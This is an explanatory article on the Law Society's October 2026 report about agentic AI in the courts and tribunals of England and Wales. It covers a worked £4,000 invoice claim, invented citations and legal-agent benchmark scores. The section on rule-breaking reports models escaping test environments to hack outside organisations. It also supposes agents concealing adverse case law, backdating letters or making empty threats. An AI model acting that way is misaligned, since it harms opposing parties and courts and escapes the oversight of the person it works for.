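# The Law Society's October 2026 warning on agentic AI and the justice system of England and Wales

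## The October 2026 warning and the institutions it concerns

*The future of agentic AI in the justice system* is a foresight report that the Law Society of England and Wales, the professional body for solicitors, published on 5 October 2026. It covers the courts, the tribunals and the ways of settling a dispute outside them. A foresight report explores what could happen, usually through interviews and desk research, and does not measure what is happening now. Agentic AI systems, or agents, take a goal, plan the steps towards it and carry them out with little human direction. The Law Society looked at what would follow if agents began to draft claims, negotiate settlements, sort court files and inform judges' reasoning. It predicted that agents could become the usual way for people to reach the justice system.

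Legal news sites covered the report at once but emphasised different points. Hilborne's (2026) article for Legal Futures, *Agentic AI could become "default doorway" into justice system*, led with the prediction about access. Family Law, a site for family lawyers, ran the headline *Law Society warns agentic AI is outpacing justice system safeguards*. The headline doesn't put "outpacing" in quotation marks, so the word counts as the site's summary rather than the Law Society's wording.

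The Law Society had made a similar appeal in May 2026, when it wanted stronger guidance and safeguards as the use of AI spread through the justice system (Thorne, 2026), but that appeal concerned the preparation of court documents, not agents. The word "outpacing" also appears in a July 2026 review from the Nuffield Foundation, a research charity. In *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), it means more narrowly that the justice system is adopting AI faster than anyone produces independent evidence of its effects on the public. Missing evidence and missing safeguards are different problems, because a court can have strict rules for a tool that nobody has evaluated, or no rules for one that has been thoroughly evaluated.

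### Courts, tribunals and people without lawyers

England and Wales share one legal system, while Scotland and Northern Ireland each have their own. The courts of England and Wales hear criminal prosecutions, family cases and civil disputes, such as a claim over an unpaid invoice or a landlord's attempt to recover a flat. Tribunals are specialist bodies, most of which hear challenges to state decisions on matters such as benefits, immigration or tax. Employment tribunals hear workers' claims against employers. Tribunals follow less formal procedures than courts, but their rulings also bind the parties.

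Bufton (2024), in *Are AI Judges On The Way?*, defines alternative dispute resolution as any dispute resolution outside the court system, including simple negotiation. In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides reach their own settlement. In arbitration, they agree to accept a private decision-maker's ruling. Bufton, of the law firm Travers Smith, would start automation with commercial disputes resolved outside court, because courts exercise the state's coercive power over individuals and depend on public trust. That reasoning is more convincing for two companies that knowingly chose arbitration than for a customer whose only practical route to a refund is a scheme the trader picked.

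Someone who takes part in a case without a lawyer is a litigant in person. Some people prefer to speak for themselves, but many cannot afford a lawyer and cannot get legal aid, the public funding that pays for one. Slides from the City of London Solicitors' Company's *Masters Lecture 2026* (2026) give two figures:

- In 80% of private family cases (disputes between individuals, such as separated parents), at least one party has no lawyer.
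- In housing possession cases, where a landlord or lender wants the home back, 60–70% of defendants have no lawyer at the court hearing.

These are round numbers from a slide and give only a rough sense of scale. The family figure counts cases rather than people, so if each case has two parties, anywhere from 40% to 80% of the parties could be without a lawyer. A tenant who is unrepresented at the hearing may also have had advice the week before. The numbers still matter a good deal for judging the October report. For many of these people the alternative to an agent is no help at all, so comparing the agent with a competent solicitor would be the wrong test.

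Where people live also makes a difference. According to Law Society research reported by Today's Conveyancer, changes to legal aid have left 90% of the population without local support in some areas of law. Someone with a housing adviser nearby but nobody who handles education cases would still fall within the 90%.

Delay is another problem, and the most acute backlog is in the criminal courts. The Law Society's *21st Century Justice Final Report* (2025) describes the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for justice, as occupied first with overcrowded prisons and the backlog in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. The Ministry of Justice was also under instructions to find savings. In civil justice, the Law Society attributes delays partly to a lack of digital systems. Only 23% of county court systems are fully digital, according to its figures in Today's Conveyancer. The county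 court handles most civil claims, so this also limits the use of AI agents, which cannot process files that exist only on paper.

### Who runs the system and who speaks for whom

The Law Society represents solicitors, the lawyers whom most people with a legal problem meet first. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) and lawtech* gives its aim as promoting, protecting and supporting solicitors, the rule of law and justice. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), rather than the Law Society, handles day-to-day regulation. It authorises solicitors and their firms and acts against those who break its rules. The SRA's *Agentic AI in legal services* describes Garfield AI as the first AI-driven law firm the SRA has authorised.

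The Ministry of Justice makes policy and holds the budget. In July 2025 it published a three-year plan for embedding AI across the justice system and set up a Justice AI Unit to carry it out (Nuffield Foundation). Sarah Sackman, a minister, said in September 2026 that the government could not allow a two-tier system, with City law firms at the cutting edge and courts "stuck in the analogue age" (Rose, 2026, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*).

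HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) is the ministry's agency for running the courts and tribunals, including their buildings, clerks, online forms and hearing lists. Its recent reform programme cost more than £1 billion. HMCTS would most likely be the body to install any AI agent that sorts incoming claims or books hearings.

Judges decide cases independently of the ministry that funds the courts, and they have taken a collective position on AI. Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge, said in a statement that AI may support the work of the courts but may not replace judicial decision-making, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The incoming Master of the Rolls, the judge at the head of civil justice, promised a "cautious but positive" approach, as Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*.

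The Civil Justice Council advises on civil justice and its procedure, and can recommend new rules but not make them. New Law Journal reported that the council had set up a working group on AI, under Birss, and consulted on the use of AI in preparing court documents. At the end of October 2026, the council recommended requiring people to tell the court when they used AI to prepare a witness statement or an expert report, as Legal Futures reported in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

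A single agent could do work that involves several of these bodies in an afternoon. For example, a tenant who receives notice of possession proceedings could hand the papers to an agent, which drafts a defence, files it through an HMCTS form, offers the landlord's solicitor a repayment plan and prepares a summary for the judge. If the tenant's solicitor set the agent to work, the SRA can call that solicitor to account. If the tenant used the agent directly, the tenant may not have a solicitor, and HMCTS and the judge see only the documents they receive.

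### What the Law Society predicted

Most of the claims in the October report come with a "could" or a "may". In Hilborne's account, the main ones are these:

- Agents could become the "default doorway" into justice, picking up legal problems before people recognise them, explaining their rights and pursuing the matter for them.
- This could be the "largest expansion of legal capability in history", or justice could turn into something that people subscribe to or go without.
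- The "new gatekeepers of justice" could sit inside technology platforms, where commercial incentives and hidden design choices would shape what people learn about their rights.
- The legal system could move from human decisions with machine help to machine actions under human supervision, and it would then be harder to tell where human accountability begins and ends.
- The back office of the courts could become a "hidden brain" that predicts demand, ranks cases and settles which route each one takes.
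- Agents that link case management, scheduling, communication and resources could together make up a "self-driving justice system".
- AI that finds the authorities, frames the legal questions and ranks the arguments could influence judges' conclusions and, in time, their sense of what a reasonable decision is.

The Law Society acknowledged that agentic AI is not yet deployed in the justice system, writing only that "the conditions for its emergence are beginning to develop".

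Some of the Law Society's claims are easier to test than others. The claim about expansion or exclusion allows for both outcomes, so neither could refute it. In the Law Society's view, the outcome will depend on whether people have "meaningful control" over the systems that interpret their rights. The claims about the back office and about judges are easier to test because they describe particular mechanisms, which a researcher could look for in a court in a few years' time.

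The admission is also hard to reconcile with Family Law's headline, because agents that are not yet working in the courts cannot be outpacing anything there. The headline's present tense makes sense only if it covers the technology in general, or people's use of it outside official channels. The second reading has some support, as the Nuffield Foundation found that judges, practitioners and litigants in person were already using AI informally, outside any pilot or formal design process. That finding covers AI of every sort, agentic or not, but it does mean that "not yet deployed" describes what institutions have installed and is a weak guide to what a party to a case is doing at home.

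### How it reached those predictions

The Law Society interviewed 11 experts in the justice system for the October report. It also used 19 interviews with people "at the leading edge of AI in the legal sector" from its April 2026 study, *The future of agentic AI in legal practice*. The remaining evidence came from desk research on China, Estonia, the UK and the US, and from discussions with members.

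A method like this is good at finding possibilities. People who build or buy these systems know which tasks they are trying to hand over, and people who work in courts know where an error would do damage. Together they can identify a plausible chain of events that neither group would have described alone. The method does not produce probabilities, error rates, or estimates of how many litigants would gain or lose. An example from Estonia or China can show that somebody has built a system, but not that the same system would work, or be lawful, in the county court.

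Nineteen of the 30 interviews were with people the Law Society had picked as leaders in the field for a study of legal practice, not of courts. These people may well expect faster change than the average solicitor or court clerk does. But their interviews were at least five months old by October 2026, a long time in this field, and that delay would tend to make the findings underestimate what agents can do. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

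*AI in legal practice*, a review by the technology-law body SCL, describes the Law Society's April study as "structured foresight" that maps where AI is heading without prescribing a model for adopting it. The reviewer also found the study candid about vendors, whose marketing the Law Society described as a "press release circus". The study found that most of what vendors presented as agentic in UK legal practice was generative AI (software that produces text on request) working within fixed workflows, with a lawyer checking the results. The Law Society was therefore already sceptical of the industry's claims in April, and its October admission about the courts is consistent with that.

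The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice policy brief* (2026) mapped 45 AI tools in the justice field and found a public evaluation for only 7 of them, about 16%. The other 38 may have had unpublished internal tests. But unlike a prediction about a "hidden brain", the figure describes tools that exist, and other people can check it.

### The Law Society's stake in the answer

Solicitors have an obvious interest in whether AI agents replace them as the first place people take a legal problem. The Law Society has also defended the present system of regulation for some time. In the Law Society's *The legal sector needs clarity more than flexibility*, its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, argued that current regulation reflects safeguards that Parliament considered vital, and that new technology should not expose clients to "unregulated risks". A rule that keeps out unregulated competitors may protect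 the public, but it also protects solicitors' income, and we can't tell which of these motivates someone just because they argue for the rule.

Protecting the profession's territory is too simple an explanation for the October report. Agents could make solicitors' own work cheaper and more profitable, and the Law Society has itself proposed an AI-backed service for civil justice. Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for “one-stop shop” AI platform for civil justice* describes a single point of entry, modelled on the NHS 111 health line, that would help people understand their problem and send them to the right source of help. The Law Society cited a generative AI tool for employment law, on which the SRA was working with the Access to Justice Foundation and Bangor University, as a sign of what such technology could do for people who now get no help. Given that proposal, the October warning about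 gatekeepers seems to be more about who should own the entry point, and on what terms, than about whether software should provide it.

The Law Society's claims are best weighed separately. Its concessions that agents are not yet in the courts and that they could enormously expand legal capability do not help its members' case, which makes them somewhat more credible. Its claim that commercial platforms would distort access to justice suits solicitors very well, so although it may be true, it needs support from people with less at stake.

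Brett Dixon was the public face of the report. He was vice president of the Law Society until October 2026, the month the report came out, when he became president. The presidency changes hands at the annual general meeting each October. Dixon is the 182nd president, according to the Law Gazette's *All Law Society activity articles*. He is a litigator and an accredited mediator, and the Law Society's *Office holders and chief executive* lists him as a past chair of its Civil Justice Committee.

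Hilborne's article paraphrases his message in a photo caption: legal judgement cannot be delegated. "Cannot" might mean that machines are unable to exercise legal judgement, a claim about technology that may stop being true. It might instead mean that a lawyer must not hand over responsibility for a judgement, however capable the machine. Richard Susskind, a professor who has long written about technology and the law, disputes the comfort that lawyers take from the first reading. He argued in September 2026 that they are wrong to expect the need for human judgement to keep AI from taking over most of their role, as Rose (2026) reported in *Susskind*. The second reading is compatible with his argument, because AI could do most of a solicitor's work while the law still required a named solicitor to answer for it.

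## What an AI agent does in a legal case, and how it goes wrong

Whether a piece of software counts as an agent depends on who picks the next step and who carries it out. An unpaid invoice shows the differences:

| System | Who picks the next step | What it does about the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule automation | The programmer, in advance | Sends every late customer the same reminder after seven days |
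| Chatbot | The user, one question at a time | Explains what interest the user can claim |
| Drafting assistant | The user | Writes a demand letter in the user's word processor and leaves it there |
| Agent | The agent, within limits that the user sets | Finds the contract, works out that payment is late, sends the demand and watches for a reply |

The last three rows can all involve the same AI model. Someone turns a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to an email account, a browser or a payment card and letting it run in a loop. It takes a step, reads the result and picks another step, until the goal appears to be met. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ashfords, lists processing refunds, updating records and starting transactions among the things such a system may do. At an event run by the SRA, the lawyer Lisa McClory described a design in which one central agent coordinates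 several specialist ones. Alexandra Lennox, of the property AI company Orbital, compared a chatbot to a student who answers a lecturer's questions, and an agentic system to one who can plan an essay, write it and upload it to the right place.

The upload matters most in a legal case. A bad letter takes a few minutes to fix while it is still a draft, but nobody can take it back once the other side has read it.

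### The Law Society's narrower definition

The Law Society defined agentic AI differently in its earlier report, *The future of agentic AI in legal practice*. It wrote that agentic systems "set goals, plan actions and execute strategies without the need for human instruction". It distinguished them from generative AI and from "AI agents", a term it used for systems that work within bounds a human sets by starting them. In the SCL review of the report, Tombs (2026) traces the distinction to two academic papers. Under this distinction, an AI agent is narrow and reactive, though it can use tools, while agentic AI coordinates several agents, breaks a goal into parts, plans over a long period and adapts as things change.

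The SRA's speakers and Ashfords make no such distinction and use "agent" for any agentic system. Ashfords would therefore call a system told to recover one debt an agent, but the Law Society might not count it as agentic AI, because a human set the goal.

Sources give different publication dates for the earlier report. Tombs gives February 2026. Bajina, in *Is the legal profession ready for agentic AI?*, gives April, and the Law Society's list of resources puts 14 April beside the title. The dates in that list seem to be when pages were last updated, since it gives June 2026 for a 2023 introductory guide to generative AI. The report may have been published in February and updated in April, which would fit all three sources, but this is a guess.

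Accounts of its main finding also differ slightly. Tombs reports that genuinely agentic AI was not yet in use in UK legal practice. Bajina, who works for the software company Kord, reports only that there was no evidence of its use. The Law Society's 19 interviews could support this weaker claim, but the stronger one would need a survey of firms. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, reported that fewer than 20% of firms were implementing agentic systems and that half were planning or considering it. The 20% figure is only an upper limit, but it suggests that some firms had started.

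Much of this disagreement probably comes from the definitions. The more closely a lawyer supervises a system, the less sense it makes to call it autonomous, a tension that the Law Society identified and Tombs highlights. The SRA requires solicitors to supervise AI output, so a firm that complies is not using agentic AI by the Law Society's definition, however capable its software becomes. The claim that no agentic AI is in use could therefore remain true for years while firms hand over more and more of the work. Tombs expects roughly this, with firms gradually delegating agent-like functions and no single moment at which legal practice becomes agentic.

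### An unpaid £4,000 invoice

Suppose a café ignores a £4,000 invoice from a self-employed joiner who fitted its shelves. She could start by pasting the contract into a chatbot and asking what she can do. She gets an explanation of interest on late payments and a draft letter. Then she decides whether the letter is right, whom to send it to and when. Two weeks later she has to remember to ask what happens next. The chatbot may be wrong at any point, but nothing reaches the café or the court unless she passes it on.

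To use an agent, she connects her email, her accounts and a browser, and types a single instruction to get the invoice paid. The agent reads the contract and first decides who owes the money. The invoice names "Harbour Café", which could be a limited company or just the owner's trading name. The agent also has to decide whether there is a dispute. If the owner wrote in March that a shelf had come loose, a careful adviser would deal with the shelf before demanding the money. An agent that overlooks the email will pursue a claim that the café can defend.

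The next step is to work out the interest. Because both sides are businesses, the Late Payment of Commercial Debts (Interest) Act 1998 entitles the joiner to interest at 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate, plus a fixed £70 for a debt of this size. With a base rate of 4%, for example, she could charge 12%, which is £480 a year or about £1.32 a day. If the contract already provides a substantial remedy for late payment, that remedy applies instead. The Act does not cover private customers, so against one she could only ask the court for interest under the County Courts Act 1984, usually at 8%, or £320 a year. The agent also decides whether to claim the interest at all. No statute settles this second choice, and the joiner might rather waive the interest and keep the customer.

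The letter before claim is the first thing the agent sends to anyone outside the business, and the rules it follows depend on who it decided the customer was. For a limited company, the court's general guidance on conduct before a claim treats 14 days as a reasonable time to reply in a simple case. If the owner trades in her own name, the Pre-Action Protocol for Debt Claims applies. It gives her 30 days to reply, and the joiner must enclose an information sheet, a reply form and an income and spending form. The letter should also go by post unless the debtor has asked for something else, so an agent that can only send email would break the protocol even if it wrote the letter correctly. A sole trader is therefore treated as an individual for the letter, even though the agent treats her as a business when it works out the interest.

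The café may then offer £3,000 by Friday. If the joiner accepts, she gets most of the money quickly but gives up the rest. If the agent replies "agreed" from her account, it has probably committed her to a binding settlement without any court being involved.

If no money arrives, the agent can fill in the claim on the HMCTS website and pay the fee with the joiner's card. It chooses whom to sue, how much to claim and how to describe what happened. The Civil Procedure Rules require the joiner or her legal representative to sign a statement of truth. Anyone who signs a false statement without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court. The agent can type her name in the signature box, and a typed name doesn't show whether she read the claim.

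Then the agent waits. The café has 14 days from service of the claim to file a defence, or 28 days if it first files an acknowledgment of service, a form confirming that it has received the claim. On Money Claim Online, the court treats a claim as served on the fifth day after issue. A defence moves the case to the small claims track, the simplified procedure for most claims up to £10,000, where a person will probably have to explain the dispute over the shelves. If the café files nothing and the joiner does nothing for six months after the deadline, the rules automatically halt the claim. Fixed-rule software can count these days at least as well as an agent, and anyone can inspect its rules.

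Once the deadline passes without a response, the agent can request default judgment. For a fixed sum, the court enters this judgment without a judge considering whether the café owes the money, so any earlier mistake about the customer or the amount carries into the judgment. The judgment stays on a public register for six years unless the café pays within a month, and lenders check that register. The café has to apply to have the judgment set aside. The court must agree if the joiner obtained it too early, and may agree if the café has a real prospect of defending the claim.

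The last large choice is how to enforce the judgment. The joiner can send bailiffs to take goods, ask the court to freeze money in the café's bank account, or seek a charge over property the café owns. The right method depends on what the café has, so the agent must find this out before it applies and pays another fee. An order to deduct money from wages works only against an individual with an employer, so it can't be used against a company or, in most cases, a self-employed owner.

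At nearly every stage, the rules are easy to look up, so the agent's main contribution is deciding which one applies. That depends on facts scattered through emails and company records. Mistakes also become harder to correct as the case goes on, since an apology can fix a wrong letter but undoing a wrong judgment requires a court application.

### Whether anyone is using agents yet

The closest existing service to this example is Garfield AI, which helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. But according to the SRA, Garfield "is not autonomous" and takes a step only if the client has approved it. Slides from the City of London Solicitors' Company list other consumer products for parts of the same work, such as Casecraft.AI, which guides people through the small claims process, and Tenant Defender, which responds to a landlord's eviction notice. The list is weak evidence that people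 use agents, because a product can guide someone through a procedure without choosing or doing anything on their behalf.

General-purpose agents are a better test of the claim "not yet used". OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported that Dots can browse the web unprompted, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Apart from the posted letter, an undefended invoice claim involves much the same tasks, namely sending emails, filling in web forms and paying by card. Meta has a rival agent called Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported.

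None of this proves that anyone in England has used a Dot to sue a customer. Zuckerberg counted accounts in two other countries, and people may open accounts and never use them. But the Law Society's finding from spring 2026 concerned law firms, so it doesn't show what people such as a joiner with a $20 subscription were doing by December. She needs no procurement process or permission from the SRA to try a Dot on her own invoice.

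### Invented cases

A hallucination is false material that an AI system presents as fact. In legal work, the best-known form is a non-existent court case cited as authority for a point of law. The Divisional Court, a senior panel of the High Court, gave the leading English judgment in June 2025, when it decided *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister challenging a council over housing had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to produce them, but the court thought that she had either done so or deliberately invented the cases. In the second case, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited for the claimant did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

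According to Bajina's summary of the judgment, the court held that a tool such as ChatGPT could not do reliable legal research, and warned that lawyers who put unchecked output before a court risked sanctions as serious as contempt proceedings. False citations continued after the warning, but nobody can say exactly how common they are, because one is discovered only when somebody looks it up.

A later episode at Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, shows why telling people to check AI output is not enough. A junior associate used AI on a court application without the knowledge of the lawyers responsible for the case. The Law Gazette reported that the judge could read the chat transcript, which contained repeated reminders to check the citations against authoritative sources. A user who ignores reminders on the screen is unlikely to do better with an agent, which can go on to the next step while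 nobody is watching.

Unlike the chatbots of 2025, agents can search a database and open the cases they cite. That should make invented cases rarer, but it doesn't make the research reliable. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 expert-written questions of American law, giving them web search, case-law search and tools for reading pages. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly. Scores were lower on questions that required reconciling conflicting authorities. Spending more on a question, or making more searches, did not predict a better answer.

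Developers have released newer models since, and the questions concern American law, so 42.9% is probably too low for the best agents of December 2026 and is weak evidence of how well agents handle English law. The marking is also strict, but as Drozdov and colleagues point out, a single missing authority or out-of-date citation can make a plausible answer unusable. Errors like these are harder to catch than an invented case. David Howorth, of the legal software company Avvoka, told the Law Gazette that invented citations are the most obvious kind of AI error, since a cited rule "either exists or it doesn't".

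The joiner's claim may cite no cases, so a hallucination in her papers would more likely be an invented promise by the café to pay, or a wrong date in a contract clause. Searching a legal database would not reveal either error. She is the only person on her side who could spot the mistake, but she delegated the work so that she would not have to read it.

### Small errors over many steps

An agent can also fail without inventing anything, simply because a long job gives it many chances to slip. Suppose the invoice takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at any other, the chance of a faultless case is:

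0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About one case in three would contain at least one error. Now add a check that catches nine errors in ten, and assume that someone corrects every error it catches. The error rate at each step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of a faultless case becomes:

0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.96

Real errors are rarely independent. If the agent wrongly decides that the café is a limited company, it will allow 14 days instead of 30, sue the wrong defendant, obtain a worthless judgment and try to enforce it. If average accuracy at each step stays at 98%, this clustering of errors in the same cases raises the share of faultless cases above 67%. In the extreme, 2% of cases would go wrong at every step and the other 98% would be faultless. There would be fewer bad cases, but each would be much worse, and a person who spot-checks a handful of files could easily miss them.

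Checks can also lose their independence if the same model does the work and then reviews it, because whatever led it to misread the contract the first time may do so again. A check that catches only half the errors would raise the figure from 67% to 82%, well short of 96%.

Tests of agents on whole legal tasks show the same gap between steps and results. The legal AI company Harvey built the Legal Agent Benchmark, in which an agent receives a file of documents and must produce finished work, such as a report on the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. Experts break each task into criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets every one. The newest results, in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), date from 19 November. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, meeting 96.3% of the criteria but passing only 27.1% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met almost as many criteria (94.6%)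 but passed only 16.3% of the tasks.

The simple formula comes close to these figures. If every task had 35 equally hard and independent criteria, a model that met 96.3% of them would pass 27% of tasks, and one that met 94.6% would pass 14%. The match shows that small, independent errors could produce a pass rate near 27%. It doesn't show that the errors are independent, because the number 35 was chosen here to fit the first result and real tasks vary in length and difficulty.

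An agent's work may still be useful when it fails a task. A solicitor who receives a report that meets 96 of 100 criteria can fix the four failures and save a day's work. The joiner can't do that, because she doesn't know what the failures are. Vals AI used two AI models as judges. It ranked only AI models, so the table doesn't show how often a human solicitor would meet every criterion. The tasks are also weighted towards company and commercial work and allow no internet access, and none tests whether an agent can take a debt through the county court.

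Scores on versions of this benchmark have risen quickly. Harvey's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that the best model passed 7.1% of tasks in May 2026. In July, the best score in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) was 14.2%. The three figures are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis used different software and a single AI judge, and before the November run Harvey removed 17 criteria that nobody could have met. Still, scores could rise well above 27%.

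In Harvey's data, agents that reviewed a draft and then revised it passed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average, and agents that drafted without any later review passed 1.2 points fewer, according to Grupen and colleagues. Those gains are worthwhile when the best score is 7.1%, but they are far smaller than the jump from 67% to 96% in the calculation. Grupen and colleagues did not control which agents checked their work, so part of the gain may come from better models checking more often.

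*Parthenon Law* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which stronger models meet more criteria but rarely complete a whole matter. It attributes this less to the models than to the lack of an organised system of work around them. It proposes that a separate evaluator mark the work and that the system then change its checklists and tools, but not the model, much as a firm changes its procedures after a bad result. This would help more with recurring errors, such as always forgetting the reply form, than with a one-off error like the loose shelf.

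### Breaking rules to reach the goal

The failures above are mistakes in carrying out the right task. An agent can also competently do something it should not do because it helps to reach the goal. The Law Gazette's *Do solicitors need a new type of insurance* reports that in 2026 Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had got out of the test environment and hacked outside organisations.

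Tom Sorell, a professor of politics and philosophy at Warwick University, published *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* in Legal Futures in November 2026 with Josh Kelsall and Maria Liakata. They argue that developers have not prioritised rule-following during users' tasks when training general-purpose models, and that "rogue" behaviour results. They then ask whether this has lessons for lawyers, who can increasingly choose between a general model and a specialised legal product.

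The first example is Zack Shapiro, an American lawyer who uses Anthropic's Claude for mergers and acquisitions. Shapiro prefers the general model because its developer keeps improving it and because he could teach it his own way of working, partly by having it analyse their past conversations. He describes how the buyer's lawyers demanded new terms at 7pm the night before a deal was due to close. Within minutes, by his account, Claude found that two of the demands contradicted statements the buyer's side had already confirmed. Claude also drafts replies in his style for him to review. This saves him the cost of several junior lawyers.

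Shapiro is reporting on his own work, and he chose to describe a success. His arrangement is fairly safe in one respect, because he sees the drafts before anyone else does. But the junior lawyers he no longer needs would also have read the papers, and any of them might have objected to something improper. With only one reviewer, working late against a deadline, much depends on whether the model follows the rules without being reminded.

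Legal work has many temptations of this kind, because a lawyer's duties often conflict with the client's wish to win. According to an SRA presentation, solicitors may put forward only arguments that are properly arguable, must not waste the court's time, and must draw the court's attention to cases and statutes likely to affect the outcome. That last duty applies even when a case helps the other side. An agent whose only goal is to win has a better chance if it leaves such a case out. Every line of the resulting document could be accurate, so a check for false citations would not reveal the omission.

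The joiner's agent could also take shortcuts, such as threatening the café with bailiffs before any court has given judgment, writing to the café's suppliers about the debt, or backdating the letter before claim so that the 30 days appear to have passed. Each might get the £4,000 paid sooner. The instruction "Get this invoice paid" does not forbid any of them, and the joiner might never learn why the café paid.

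How likely this is is uncertain. The Law Gazette noted that nobody had reported a legal AI system going rogue, and most of the incidents that worry Sorell and his colleagues came from tests in which the models' task was to attack computer systems. An agent chasing an invoice has less reason to break into anything, and fewer tools for doing so. But a café owner who receives a frightening letter has no equivalent of the security staff who look for intruders at a hacked company, and no easy way to tell that an agent wrote the letter or that its threat is empty.

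## AI as the usual way into the justice system

The Law Society's predicted "default doorway" would do more than explain someone's rights when asked, which a chatbot can already do. An agent needs standing access to a person's email or bank account to spot a problem they haven't noticed, and permission to send letters and file forms to pursue it.

Suppose a tenant in England paid a £1,000 deposit and her landlord never protected it in an approved scheme, which the law required him to do within 30 days. A court can order him to pay her a penalty of one to three times the deposit, so up to £3,000. If she has never heard of this rule, she won't ask anyone about it, but an agent that reads her email could notice that no scheme had sent a confirmation and tell her.

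In the Law Society's argument, a gatekeeper is whoever decides which problems count as legal, which remedies people see and which steps are easy. The tenant's AI agent would decide all three. It might dismiss the missing confirmation as a clerical error. It might suggest asking the landlord to protect the deposit late, without mentioning the penalty. Or it might offer to send a polite email with one tap but leave her to find the court form herself. She would keep all her legal rights, and nobody would have refused her anything, but she would be unlikely to claim the £3,000.

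Gatekeepers of this kind already exist. A solicitor who works for no win, no fee turns away good claims that are too small to pay, and the legal aid rules exclude whole areas of law. The Law Society implied as much when it wrote that the "new gatekeepers of justice" may not sit in courts or law firms. Its objection therefore has to be that the new gatekeepers would be worse, or harder to challenge, than the old ones. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

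1. People with legal problems will turn to AI before they turn to anyone else.
2. Commercial companies will supply that AI.
3. The companies' incentives will shape what the AI suggests.
4. Users will not see this happening.
5. Access to justice will therefore depend on private design choices.

The Law Society's claim is about what would follow "if commercial AI systems become the main route". It could be right about that even if people never come to rely on AI that much.

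### How many people ask AI first

The most direct figures on public use come from JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. They used the online panel Prolific, with quotas to match the national population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,428 reported a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had asked an AI chatbot for help, information or advice about it. Use was highest among people aged 18 to 24, at 26%, and fell to 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

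One in six is far too few to make AI the usual way into the justice system. The figure also counts anyone who used a chatbot at any point in a dispute, so it doesn't show how many asked one first. It may be too high for the whole population, because people who fill in surveys online are probably more comfortable with software than average. It may also be too low for December 2026, since the survey is almost a year old and the disputes go back up to two years before that. Some people might also not have counted it as using a chatbot if they read an AI-written answer at the top of their search results.

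The comparison most likely to interest solicitors is between people who asked a chatbot and people who didn't:

| | Asked a chatbot | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| People with a recent dispute | 233 | 1,195 |
| Consulted a solicitor | 33.9% | 44.6% |
| Average number of sources of help | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With groups of this size, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 10.7 percentage points, but the gap doesn't show that chatbots displace solicitors. The survey covered a single point in time, and people chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. Those who did were younger and more likely to be male and in work. They may also have had different disputes. In a hypothetical case, 20% of people with a consumer dispute and 60% of people with a family dispute see a solicitor, whether or not they use AI. If consumer disputes made up 65% of chatbot users' problems and 39% of everyone else's, and family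 disputes the rest, 34% of chatbot users and 44% of the others would see a solicitor. This would produce almost the same gap as in the survey without chatbots replacing any solicitors.

Failing to get a solicitor could also lead people to use chatbots. For example, a person who rings two firms and gives up on hearing the hourly rate may then open ChatGPT. The other figures fit this explanation at least as well as the idea that chatbots displace solicitors. Only 6% of chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on AI alone. Users drew on more kinds of other help than non-users did, even if the average of 3.7 sources includes the chatbot, and JUSTICE found them somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. Even if chatbots caused the entire gap in solicitor use, they would have kept about 25 of the 1,428 people away from a solicitor.

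Both percentages for solicitors look too high to describe the public. The Ministry of Justice's *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023* measured everyday problems that may have a legal solution through the courts and tribunals. According to Legal Futures' *Only 5% of people with legal problems seek advice from solicitor*, half of the survey's 10,324 respondents had had such a problem in the previous 18 months, and 5% of those went to a solicitors' firm. In the JUSTICE sample, the two groups together come to about 43%. The difference probably comes from the wording of the question. People who say they have had a "legal dispute" have already recognised a problem as legal, and may be thinking of the kind that needs a lawyer. If the true figure for everyday problems is near 5%, chatbots can take few clients from solicitors, and any advice they replace would mostly be free advice.

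Judges have made much larger claims about how many people use AI. Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), speaking in Sydney in August as Master of the Rolls, said in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* that "every litigant" puts the problem into a chatbot before thinking of a lawyer, though he later said "almost every litigant". He had used similar words in a February speech, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, but there he confined the claim to individual litigants in person and small businesses. He cited no count in either passage. His claim and the survey may both be roughly right, because they describe different people. Most disputes never reach a court, and people who bring one there alone have more drafting to do, and so more reason to use AI, than someone arguing with a shop over a refund. But the claim is wrong if applied to everyone with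 a legal problem, judging by the only numbers available here.

### What people want from a chatbot

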